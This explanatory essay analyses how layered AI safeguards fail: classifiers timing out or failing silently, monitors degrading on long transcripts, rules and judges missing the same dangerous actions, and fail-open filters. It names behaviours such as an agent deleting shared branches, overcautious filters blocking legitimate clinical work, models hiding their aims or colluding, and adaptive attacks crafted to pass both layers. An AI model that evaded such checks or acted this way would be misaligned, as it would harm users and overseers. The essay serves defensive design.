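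Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections presumably reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but the difference suggests that people can still push back when they review a whole plan, and that a long run of small approvals is an especially poor use of their attention.

Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. A rule written to get through a busy afternoon stays in force afterwards, whereas a tired reviewer may recover overnight. The classifier mode limits the damage by suspending the broadest of these rules while it is on.

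Reviewers may also lose capacity over months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires, so people get worse at catching errors as they get used to having an agent do the work. They connect this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Their position paper draws on research in several fields but doesn't measure how reviewers decline over time. It does describe the shortcuts that overloaded reviewers use to keep up. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. The reviews still arrive on time, so a manager who tracks only the queue wouldn't notice the problem.

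Industrial control rooms have a longer record of this kind of overload. On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists an excessive number of alarms among the factors that made the operators' response less effective. The accident can't show how much harm the alarms did by themselves, because a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

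The refinery case shows that volume and danger can rise together. The emergency itself produced the alarms, so the operators had the least time for each one when they most needed to understand what was happening. A coding agent that is damaging a server may likewise trigger dozens of alerts in a minute. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the dangerous command arrived among routine prompts, and nothing else was going wrong. A load test that adds only harmless cases would miss situations like the refinery's, so some of the extra load should come from simulated emergencies.

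### Classifiers: delay, silence and missing context

A classifier doesn't get tired, but each check takes time, and the delay grows steeply as the classifier nears its capacity. Bush and colleagues use the simplest standard model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, to describe a network router. The same model can describe an invented classifier that checks ten actions a second on average, with a time-out of five seconds. Two formulas follow from it:

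average time to a verdict = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

share that times out = e^(−(capacity − arrival rate) × time-out)

| Actions arriving per second | Average time to a verdict | Share that times out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 0.005% |
| 9 | 1 second | 0.7% |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds | 8% |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds | 61% |

Increasing the load by about 4%, from 9.5 to 9.9 actions a second, takes the classifier from failing occasionally to failing on most actions. A real service has many servers and would give different figures, but failures would still rise sharply near full capacity. Software that automatically resends timed-out requests would make the rise steeper by adding to the load. The average delay is a useful warning because it starts to climb before most requests fail.

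Whether people notice the failure depends on the software around the classifier. When Claude Code fails closed, somebody will usually notice that work has stalled, but Claude Code doesn't always report the denial the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary block produces a notification and an entry in a list of recent blocks. If the classifier's reply is unreadable, or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code still blocks the action but produces no notification or list entry. An operator who counted failures from that list would miss these cases.

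A filter can fail closed and still cause a silent failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had earlier labelled these runs mostly blamed a different agent. The 45% figure is weak evidence of how often filters cause such failures in general, because every run in the collection had failed. But these runs show that the visibility of a refusal depends on how the next piece of software handles it.

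An error can go uncorrected even when the log contains evidence of it. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs from start to finish. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

If a user tells Claude Code not to push any changes to the shared server, the classifier treats the instruction as a reason to block. It doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so it has to find it in the transcript at every check. When a session becomes too long, Claude Code compacts the older parts, which can remove the message. The classifier then keeps returning prompt verdicts, but the user has lost the protection all at once, with no signal that the restriction is gone. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

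Missing information makes a case harder to judge, even in a short session. When the testing firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were harsher than normal traffic, so neither figure predicts the miss rate in daily use, but the improvement suggests that the classifier had lacked information more than processing power.

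Designers can make some of these failures visible by having the classifier refuse whatever it can't evaluate. For example, Claude Code's classifier blocks a command that deletes everything at a location held in a variable if nothing in the conversation shows what the variable contains. The agent can clear the block by writing out the actual path. This works because the missing fact is easy to identify. It would be harder to do for a command that looks complete but is misleading. A classifier's own confidence may also be a poor guide, since Reid and colleagues list frequently misstated confidence as a known weakness of language models.

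### Monitors and long transcripts

An average can hide how individual monitors fail. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested language models as monitors for a service shared by several customers. Each monitor had to decide whether a session had leaked another customer's data. One transcript is often not enough to tell, so Xu also supplied a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two answers. Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean sessions approved. Guessing scores 50%.

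With the second run and the rule, seven monitors averaged 90.0% on single-exchange sessions and 86.3% on 16-turn sessions. When Xu varied the length from 2 to 64 turns, two monitors collapsed, losing up to 39 percentage points, and the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. The average across all seven fell smoothly, which looks like ductile behaviour, but none of the monitors behaved that way. Scores on short sessions did not predict which monitors would collapse.

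The seven models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by late 2026 standards, so newer models may hold up better over 64 turns. The warning about averages still applies, so a designer has to test the particular model in the stack, at the conversation lengths expected in use, and test again after replacing it. Anthropic's figures for human reviewers could hide a similar split. A block rate of 5% might mean that every tired reviewer catches one dangerous command in twenty, or that one reviewer in twenty stays alert and the rest catch nothing. A manager would handle the two cases differently, but a study with one dangerous command per person can't show which is happening.

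Xu also tested the monitors on single transcripts, without the second run. The monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length because the transcripts didn't contain the answer. A flat curve can therefore mean that a layer provided no protection to begin with.

### Fixed rules and unfamiliar cases

A fixed rule rarely fails under high volume, because comparing a command with a list takes so little computing that the slower layers will usually run out of capacity first. But it can fail completely on an unfamiliar case. In Xu's experiments, a 20-line program checked whether a value belonged to the list of possible values for its field. When a leak put someone's blood type in a delivery address field, the program caught it every time and scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9% on the same task. When the leaked value was of the right kind, such as another customer's address,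 the program approved it every time and its score fell to 50%.

Let λ be the share of leaks in which the value is of the wrong kind. The program's score is then:

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + λ/2

At λ = 0.9 it scores 95%, and at λ = 0.5 it scores 75%. Its results might decline gradually over a year because more of the leaks were of a kind it had never been able to catch. This could look like a layer slowly wearing out, although the program would be working exactly as before. Retesting it on the original cases would give 100% every time, so a designer needs to keep adding new kinds of cases to the test.

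The rules in Claude Code have the same weakness. In one mode the agent writes a program that calls its tools, and Anthropic warns that the agent can then run shell commands in forms the rules don't match. A rule that doesn't match does nothing, so nobody is alerted. But a rule still applies late in a long session, when an instruction in the transcript may not. The two layers fail under different loads, though how often they miss the same dangerous action has to be measured separately.

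### Trained refusals

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they can't go down while the agent keeps working. Heavy traffic also doesn't make the model more likely to comply with a request it should refuse, as long as the operator keeps using the same model. If the operator switches to a smaller model during a surge, the replacement may refuse less reliably.

In the test of planted instructions described earlier, success rates differed between tasks where tools returned text and tasks where the model worked from browser screenshots. OpenAI's models were more vulnerable in the browser. A refusal rate measured on text may therefore be too optimistic for an agent that works mostly on web pages.

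A limited search up to December 2026 found no 2025 or 2026 study that measured how reliable trained refusals remain as a conversation gets longer. Xu's results on monitors are a reason not to assume that a model which refuses well at the start will refuse equally well after several hours of work. They can't replace a study of refusals, though, because spotting a leak in someone else's transcript is a different task from declining a request in one's own conversation.

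A tester would make the same harmful request after 2, 16 and 64 turns of ordinary work, repeat each version many times, and do the same with a harmless request that looks similar. Without the harmless version, a model that refused everything late in a conversation would appear to have become safer. Some conversations should also build gradually towards the request, since a model that resists an abrupt change of subject may not resist a slow one.

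### Failure behaviour of each layer

The table covers the layers that check requests or actions. It omits shutdown, which is used only when a person or another layer triggers it. The entries for reviewers and monitors each rest on one main study, and those for trained refusals are partly conjecture.

| Layer | Load that defeats it | Gradual or sudden | Silent or visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Unfamiliar forms of input; possibly long conversations | Not established | Silent, because compliance looks like ordinary work |
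| Fixed rules | Cases the rule's author didn't foresee | Sudden for each new kind of case, but gradual in the overall score | Silent |
| Classifier | Volume near capacity, or an outage | Sudden, after a period of rising delay | Usually visible if it fails closed; easy to miss if it fails open |
| Classifier | Hard cases, or facts missing from its context | Gradual as such cases become more common; sudden when an instruction drops out of the transcript | Silent, unless it refuses what it can't evaluate |
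| Monitor | Long transcripts | Depends on the model: some collapse and others hold | Silent |
| Human reviewers | Many prompts or alarms | Gradual on average, from a low starting point | Silent if decisions keep arriving on time; visible if a backlog builds up |

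## Checking whether the layers fail together

Choosing which layer fails first protects a system only if the next layer can catch what the first one misses. If a classifier approves a dangerous deletion and the monitor behind it would judge the deletion the same way, the monitor adds no protection against that deletion.

Structural engineers have an easier task, because a yielding beam limits the force that reaches the column. A classifier that misses a dangerous action passes it on unchanged, so the next layer helps only if it doesn't miss the same actions.

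Layers can fail together in two ways. A single event may disable two layers at once, for example when a classifier and a monitor run on the same company's servers and those servers go down. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a designer can often find such causes by listing what each layer depends on. Layers can also keep running but misjudge the same cases. These correlated misses are harder to find because they show up only when someone runs both layers on the same cases and compares the results.

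### The multiplication argument and its first test

The usual argument for defence in depth relies on multiplying the layers' miss rates. This is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the first layer doesn't change the probability of a miss by the second.

Software engineers made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

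Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such inputs if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared failures too, so local teaching could not explain the result. Several programmers had made similar mistakes in geometry. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The students also gave "surprisingly similar" answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts had been hardest.

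Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had used a poor development process. Nearly five years after the first report, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a group led by NASA had since found the same dependence in 20 other programs. They also pointed out that they had never called redundancy useless. A single program failed on average 0.0007 of the time, and a vote of three failed 0.00004 of the time, about 17 times less often. But an engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the individual programs' failure rates would have expected the vote to fail about 0.000001 of the time, about 40 times less often than it did.

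AI-written programs show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures.

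### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Two layers don't need a common design to fail together. They only need to find the same cases hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this, originally for a model that writes flawed code and another that should detect the flaw. Applied to two safeguards, it becomes:

joint miss rate = product of the two average miss rates + covariance

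The covariance is positive when the two layers tend to miss the same cases. Suppose nine in ten dangerous actions are easy to catch and each layer misses 2% of them, while the rest are hard and each layer misses 82%. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers err independently within each group, their joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, compared with the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

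Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards against harmful requests. They found signs that much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard. They first ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement). When they then attacked each safeguard separately, no two safeguards' failures were measurably more correlated than those two runs. The experiment used two small open models from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

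Their work also shows that testing safeguards separately can mislead a designer. If testers tailor one attack to a filter and another to a classifier, they learn which harmful requests can get past each layer, but not whether a single input can get past both, as it must to defeat the stack. Even when testers use the same inputs on each layer, separate tests can miss how one layer changes what reaches the next. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results for single safeguards and compared them with attacks on the whole stack, the combined figure overestimated the stack's protection in every comparison precise enough to tell.

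### Rules and models on the same 560 dangerous actions

The most relevant measurement for coding agents is from October 2026. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models asked for a verdict on each action: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. An older Opus than the one requested answered some of the batches. Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a human for review. The figures below count a review as a catch.

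| | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of each layer alone | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Measured joint miss rate | 1.3% (7 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Haiku is more accurate than the rules, so a designer who compared the layers one by one would choose it to back up Opus. That stack would let through four times as many dangerous actions as Opus backed up by the rules.

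Yang expresses the difference as a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the single miss rates)

The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. The formula gives n, the number of independent layers with that mean miss rate that would produce the measured joint miss rate. For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean is 11.9%, so n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 4.38 / 2.13 = 2.06, about the same as two independent layers. For Haiku and Opus, it is 10.5%, so n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25 = 1.32, well short of two.

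The other pairs all fit the pattern. Two judges together were worth between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth between 1.80 and 2.13. Using models from different companies made little difference. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was tested on two of the three collections of actions, and its pairs with each of the other judges were worth between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

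In the same data, Opus missed 59 of the dangerous actions. Haiku also missed 29 of those 59 (49%), compared with 10.5% of dangerous actions overall. The rules missed 7 of the 59 (12%), which is close to their usual rate. A fallback's miss rate therefore depends on why the first layer failed. If Opus goes offline and the outage doesn't also disable Haiku, Haiku receives every case and should miss about one dangerous action in ten. If Opus misses dangerous actions because they are too hard for it to detect, many are also hard for Haiku, which misses about half of them.

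### Counting an escalation as a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the other layers each escalated between 2 and 17. If escalations count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8% if they count as misses because the judge itself didn't stop the action.

Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when escalations no longer counted as catches, though some changed only in degree. In each case, counting them had favored the judge that escalated most. GPT-5.5 lost its rank as the most accurate judge. Its misses had seemed only weakly correlated with those of the other judges, but turned out to be about as correlated as the rest. The advantage of mixing judges from different companies shrank by half. Of the 21 dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 had appeared to catch and all three Claude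 models had missed, 8 were escalations. Finally, rules paired with a judge had clearly beaten pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons, and this rose to all 12.

Which count is right depends on the people who receive the cases. GPT-5.5 let 8 dangerous actions through outright, so if reviewers catch a share h of the 47 it escalates, the real miss rate is:

miss rate = (8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560

The testers in Anthropic's permission prompt study blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, GPT-5.5 and its reviewers together would miss 8.7%, nearly as many as if nobody had reviewed the escalated cases. Reviewers may take an escalated case more seriously than a routine prompt, which would lower the miss rate, but Yang had no human reviewers to test. Until somebody measures h, a designer can avoid the problem by reporting both counts.

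### Accuracy alone doesn't show what a layer adds

For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the dangerous actions missed by all three were stopped by an added layer, either the rules or a fourth judge. The rules and the average judge had similar miss rates (13.9% and 13.3%, counting escalations as misses), but the rules stopped 17 to 28 of each group's shared misses, while a fourth judge stopped 0 to 13.

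Making one layer more accurate can leave the whole stage no safer. When Yang extended the rules with a set written for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the same number of dangerous actions got past the whole stage, because the judges were already stopping nearly everything the new rules caught. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet it stopped two or three that each group of judges had let through.

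Layers that differ in kind, such as people and language models, still need to be accurate. In the permission prompt study, the human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. When one layer is far less accurate than the other, the equivalent-layer count is high even if the better layer's misses are all shared. This pair scored 1.92, close to full independence, but would have scored 1.88 with complete overlap. A designer needs to see that minimum beside the count, along with the number of dangerous actions that got through.

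### How far the independence of rules and models extends

The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection of 189 actions involving cloud services, databases and other areas they did not target. They missed about 6% on the other two collections, but their developers had tuned them on one and added missing rules after failures on the other. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of those its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

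The layers' independence may also weaken on new material. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude models on 558 risky shell scripts collected by a different team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rules paired with a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Pairs of judges still did worse, so the ranking held, but a designer should not assume that a pair of layers will keep a count of 2 on a new kind of work.

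The tests did not include an opponent who adapted to the safeguards. Such an opponent, knowing the rules, can write a dangerous action that matches none of them and then look for wording that the judge also approves. The two layers may therefore fail together on cases built to defeat both, even if they fail independently on ordinary cases.

Small numbers also limit the result. The pairing of rules and Opus rests on seven joint misses, and the 95% interval for its count runs from 1.72 to 2.48. Yang also formally tested whether the rules and the judges were close enough to independent, and the test failed, mostly because there were too few cases. Yang therefore detected no correlation, which is weaker than showing that there is none. In one collection, no pairing of rules and a judge jointly missed any of the 129 dangerous actions, but a true joint miss rate of 2% would be compatible with that.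 Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the much lower failure rates that life-critical software requires.

### Training techniques that share their weaknesses

The trained refusals inside a model may look like several layers, because developers combine several training techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines whether such techniques are independent, by comparing seven of them against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI model, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five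 conditions:

- capabilities advance suddenly or very far
- the model learns early in training to hide its real aims
- training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly
- checking an answer is no easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations

The two techniques that rely on other models have a sixth weakness, because the models may collude. The paper concludes that relying on these three techniques alone carries high risk. It describes a more promising combination of debate, where two models argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. In the paper's comparison, those two share only one weakness, that good behaviour may not carry over.

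Techniques that share a weakness won't necessarily fail together. The comparison records whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how often it would. If two techniques each fail 20% of the time under some condition, and do so independently, both fail at once only 4% of the time under it. The entries are also the judgement of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and no experiment supports the table as a whole.

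A better reply is that the argument covers only one part of a safeguard stack. The paper sets aside monitoring and other controls that limit harm when training has failed, and calls them promising because they are so different from the techniques it compares. For example, a rule that forbids deleting shared branches works the same way whether or not the model has learned to hide its aims. This reply is convincing for rules and access limits, but less so for a monitor that is also a language model. Developers probably trained that monitor with the same techniques, and Yang's judges missed many of the same cases even when they came from different companies. A designer planning the order of failure should therefore count all the training inside one model as a single layer, and should not count a second model as a full extra layer without testing the two together.

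### Putting a different kind of layer behind the fuse element

The layer behind the fuse element should be a different kind of safeguard. Ghanem lists what two AI systems can have in common: training data, the model they descend from, the company and its training methods, the surrounding software, the way they check, and what they check against. Buying the second model from another company removes only some of this overlap, since both companies may have trained on much of the same public text. Fixed rules, program analysers and mathematical proofs check in a different way, so they can catch failures that a model misses, but only of the kinds they cover.

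Take the agent that deletes branches on a shared server after a vague request to clean up. If the fuse element is a classifier, its likely mistake is to misclassify the request as consent. A second model reading the same request could easily make the same mistake. An account without permission to delete shared branches would stop the agent without anyone having to interpret the request. But when the user does want those branches deleted, somebody has to do it by hand.

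Difference in kind is a reason to expect the layers to fail independently, but the designer still has to check. The most direct way is to collect dangerous cases that the fuse element missed, run the fallback on only those, and divide its miss rate on them by its miss rate on dangerous cases in general. Ghanem proposes a ratio of this kind, in which 1 means independence and anything higher means that the layers tend to fail together. In Yang's data, the ratio is 0.9 when the rules are the fallback for Opus and 4.7 when Haiku is. A designer should also read the shared misses one by one. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that overlap alone can't reveal whether failures that look different have the same root cause. If the designer can identify a cause, a new rule may be able to cover it.

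## Choosing the layer that gives way first and what it does then

The end of a concrete beam makes a good fuse because damage there affects one floor, inspectors can see it, a crew can often repair it, and the beam still carries its load while it yields. When the safeguard meant to fail first gives way, it should likewise do little harm, somebody should notice at once, people should be able to undo the effects, and some protection should remain. It also must not fail in a way that pushes people to remove it. This hardly matters for beams, since nobody takes one out because it yielded in a small earthquake, but a developer can switch off an annoying safeguard in seconds.

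In a coding agent's stack, the classifier comes closest to meeting these criteria, at least during high volume or an outage. Trained refusals, fixed rules and monitors usually fail without a signal, and tired reviewers keep approving actions on time. An overloaded classifier that fails closed stops work, which people notice, and it recovers when the surge ends. But a classifier that misjudges a hard case still returns an ordinary verdict, so it can act as the fuse for hard cases only if the designer makes it refuse or escalate whatever it can't evaluate.

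### Six ways to handle an action that nobody has checked

The designer also has to decide what happens to actions the classifier can't handle. The table compares six possible responses, based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Response | Harm it does | Who notices | How people undo it | Protection that remains | Pressure to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse more | Harmless work stops | The user, at once | Retry or rephrase | Full | High |
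| Slow down | Work takes longer | Users, as waits grow | It ends with the surge | Full, until checks time out | Moderate |
| Cut permissions | Some tasks stop halfway | The user, when a task needs a missing permission | Restore the permissions | Full for the tools affected | Moderate |
| Use a weaker model | Worse answers | The user, if a notice appears | Switch back | Depends on the weaker model | Low for most users, high for a few |
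| Ask a person | Interruptions and mistaken approvals | The person, at once | Impossible for some approved actions | Low if prompts are frequent | High |
| Run it and log it | Whatever the action does | Nobody, until someone reads the log | Only if the action is reversible | None before the action | Very low |

No response does well on every measure. Refusing an action protects best but annoys users most. Running the action and logging it annoys nobody because it prevents nothing, so a designer who looked only at user complaints would choose it.

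Slowing down is the closest of the six to a yielding beam, because every action still gets checked. It suits agents better than most software, since an agent normally waits for a verdict before proposing its next step. Suppose 900 agents each propose one action a minute and the classifier can review 600 a minute. If the actions wait their turn, each agent gets a verdict every 90 seconds instead of every 60, and the queue stops growing. Delays kept growing in the earlier queueing example because new actions kept arriving however long the old ones had waited. The designer would need to set the time-out well above the extra 30 seconds and stop the software from resending requests. Slowing down doesn't help in a long outage or when the classifier misjudges hard cases.

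Cutting permissions means taking away the agent's riskier tools while the classifier isn't working properly and leaving it the rest. Claude Code's dontAsk mode works this way all the time. According to Anthropic, an agent in this mode can read files in its working directories, run read-only commands and use tools that the developer approved in advance. Claude Code denies everything that would otherwise trigger a prompt. These limits are fixed rules, so they hold even when the classifier is down. However, imposing them partway through a session may remove a permission while the agent is in the middle of a task.

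Letting an action run and logging it suits actions that people can reverse. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts, but the agent can edit ordinary files inside the project without a classifier check. Anthropic allows this because developers can review such edits through version control. If Claude Code treated deletions on a shared server the same way, the developer would have only a record of the loss.

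### Failing closed or failing open

One argument for failing closed is that an agent can retry a wrongly refused action a minute later, but nobody can take back a leaked password. Failing open also lets anyone who can overload the filter disable it. And when a filter fails closed, people complain that their work has stopped, so the operator soon learns that something is wrong.

The argument for failing open is that most requests are harmless, so during an outage a fail-closed filter mostly turns away people who have done nothing wrong. Some of them need an answer urgently, such as a nurse checking in the middle of the night how much of a drug is toxic, or a security team analyzing malware that is spreading through its network. Defenders of failing open can add that the model's trained refusals still offer some protection.

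Even a working filter can block legitimate content. In November 2025, a user named Müller asked for help on Microsoft's support forum because Azure's filter was disrupting a service that transcribed psychology sessions for licensed clinicians, with their patients' consent. The filter was blocking content that the clinicians had to document. In an outage, a fail-closed filter would block content for every user of the service.

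A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the share of requests that are dangerous, and q the share of those that the remaining layers would let through. Failing closed does less harm overall if:

harm from one dangerous request / cost of refusing one harmless request > (1 − p) / (p × q)

If one request in a thousand is dangerous and the other layers miss a fifth of those, the right-hand side is about 5,000. For a coding agent, a refusal might mean a minute's delay while the agent tries again. Failing closed is then better if a dangerous action would destroy more than 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of work, and losing a production database could easily do that. For a service that answers questions about medicines, a refusal may do far more harm than a minute's delay, and a harmful answer may add little to what people can already find in a library, so failing open may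 be better.

Both sides can object that the calculation uses averages. An attacker who causes the outage also raises p while it lasts, and refusing the nurse does much more harm than the average refusal. Both objections are reasons to decide separately for each kind of action or user instead of choosing one setting for the whole system. A fail-closed system should also tell people that the check is down, so that they don't mistake an outage for a judgement about their request and can look for help elsewhere.

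Azure OpenAI's filter blocks content it flags but lets content through when it can't check it. Microsoft doesn't explain why, though an October 2024 version of its *Content filtering* page describes the same behaviour. Microsoft advises developers to check each reply for the error entry that shows it wasn't filtered. Developers can then withhold unfiltered replies, so that the application fails closed.

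That is the best defence of Microsoft's choice, because the developer of an application knows how a refusal would affect its users and Microsoft usually doesn't. But a developer who misses the advice gets a service that fails open without having chosen it. Microsoft could keep the choice and reverse the default, withholding unfiltered replies unless the application asks for them. Even careful developers could make a mistake, because the object that contains the error is named "content_filter_result" on the 2024 page and "content_filter_results" on the current page. An application that looks for the wrong name won't find the error.

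Azure's filter does well on only the last of the five criteria, since nobody has a reason to remove a filter that lets content through when it fails. The harm from a failure depends on the application, few people will notice it, and the model's own refusals are the main protection left. Azure's separate abuse monitoring may later reveal a pattern of misuse, but it can't retract an answer that somebody has already read.

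The choice matters more for agents, because an unchecked tool call can change something in the world. Microsoft's newer guardrails can scan an agent's tool calls before they run, though this feature was still in preview in June 2026. Microsoft's overview doesn't specify whether a call goes ahead when the scan is unavailable. A customer would need to find that out before relying on the guardrails.

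### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic chose a middle course between refusing and complying for Claude Fable 5. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had made generally available, and its skills in cybersecurity and biology could help attackers, so classifiers look for requests in those areas. They also look for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests. Anthropic argued that this gave users a far better experience than an outright refusal.

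The strain on this layer comes from how hard requests are to judge, rather than how many arrive. An attacker and the engineer who has to fix a software flaw may ask about it in identical words. Anthropic chose to flag too many requests and to limit the consequences of each false alarm.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the switch worked by October 2026. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The user saw a notice, and a label on the answer named the model that wrote it. The conversation stayed with Opus until the user switched back. Users could turn off the automatic switch, in which case a flagged request paused the conversation.

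This meets the first four criteria well. Opus was already public, so its answer adds little danger. The notice makes the switch visible, the user can reverse it, and Opus has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

The fifth criterion is less certain. At launch the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average could include a group of people who trigger them constantly. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research, and it tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches. Osmani, a software developer, reported that the safeguards had sent a statistics calculator for clinical trial data to Opus for no good reason. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that the classifiers stop before any answer appears, so a biologist may have to pay for a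 false alarm. The company has since changed the biology safeguards, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the reduction in false positives as substantial.

Anthropic's policy at first was to make Fable 5's answers to requests about developing frontier language models less effective without telling the user. Willison described a "huge outcry" in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic told WIRED that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and it switched to a visible fallback. Hiding the response gives attackers less reason to change their approach, because they don't know that a classifier has caught them. But a harmless user who gets a poor answer can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so the company would lose one of its best ways of finding out how often the classifier is wrong.

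Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code and a stop reason. As with Azure, an application that checks only the success code will miss what happened. The consequence is milder than with Azure, because users get a missing or incomplete answer instead of an unfiltered one.

A weaker model is a good fallback only if its weakness makes it less dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back to another model, while the more capable Opus 5.5 passes some of them to Opus 5. Each new model therefore requires a new decision about which older model is weak enough to be its fallback. Attempts to extract either Opus model's hidden reasoning are refused outright rather than passed to another model.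 The choice is harder for a coding agent, because a weaker model may be worse at planning a cyberattack but more likely to delete the wrong database table.

### Safeguards that people switch off

Figures from Claude Code show how readily people remove a safeguard that interrupts them. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. In June 2026, the share of active command-line users who had written a permission rule for shell commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

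Annoyance doesn't explain all of this. The 25% includes any sessions in isolated environments such as containers, the only places Anthropic recommends bypass mode and where skipping the checks can be reasonable. The figure also predates auto mode becoming the default, which may have reduced it since. Still, there is little doubt that interruptions lead some developers to remove the checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away if every command needed approval, and that some bypassed the checks as a result.

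Removal changes which safeguard protects people best:

overall block rate = share of sessions with the safeguard on × block rate while it is on

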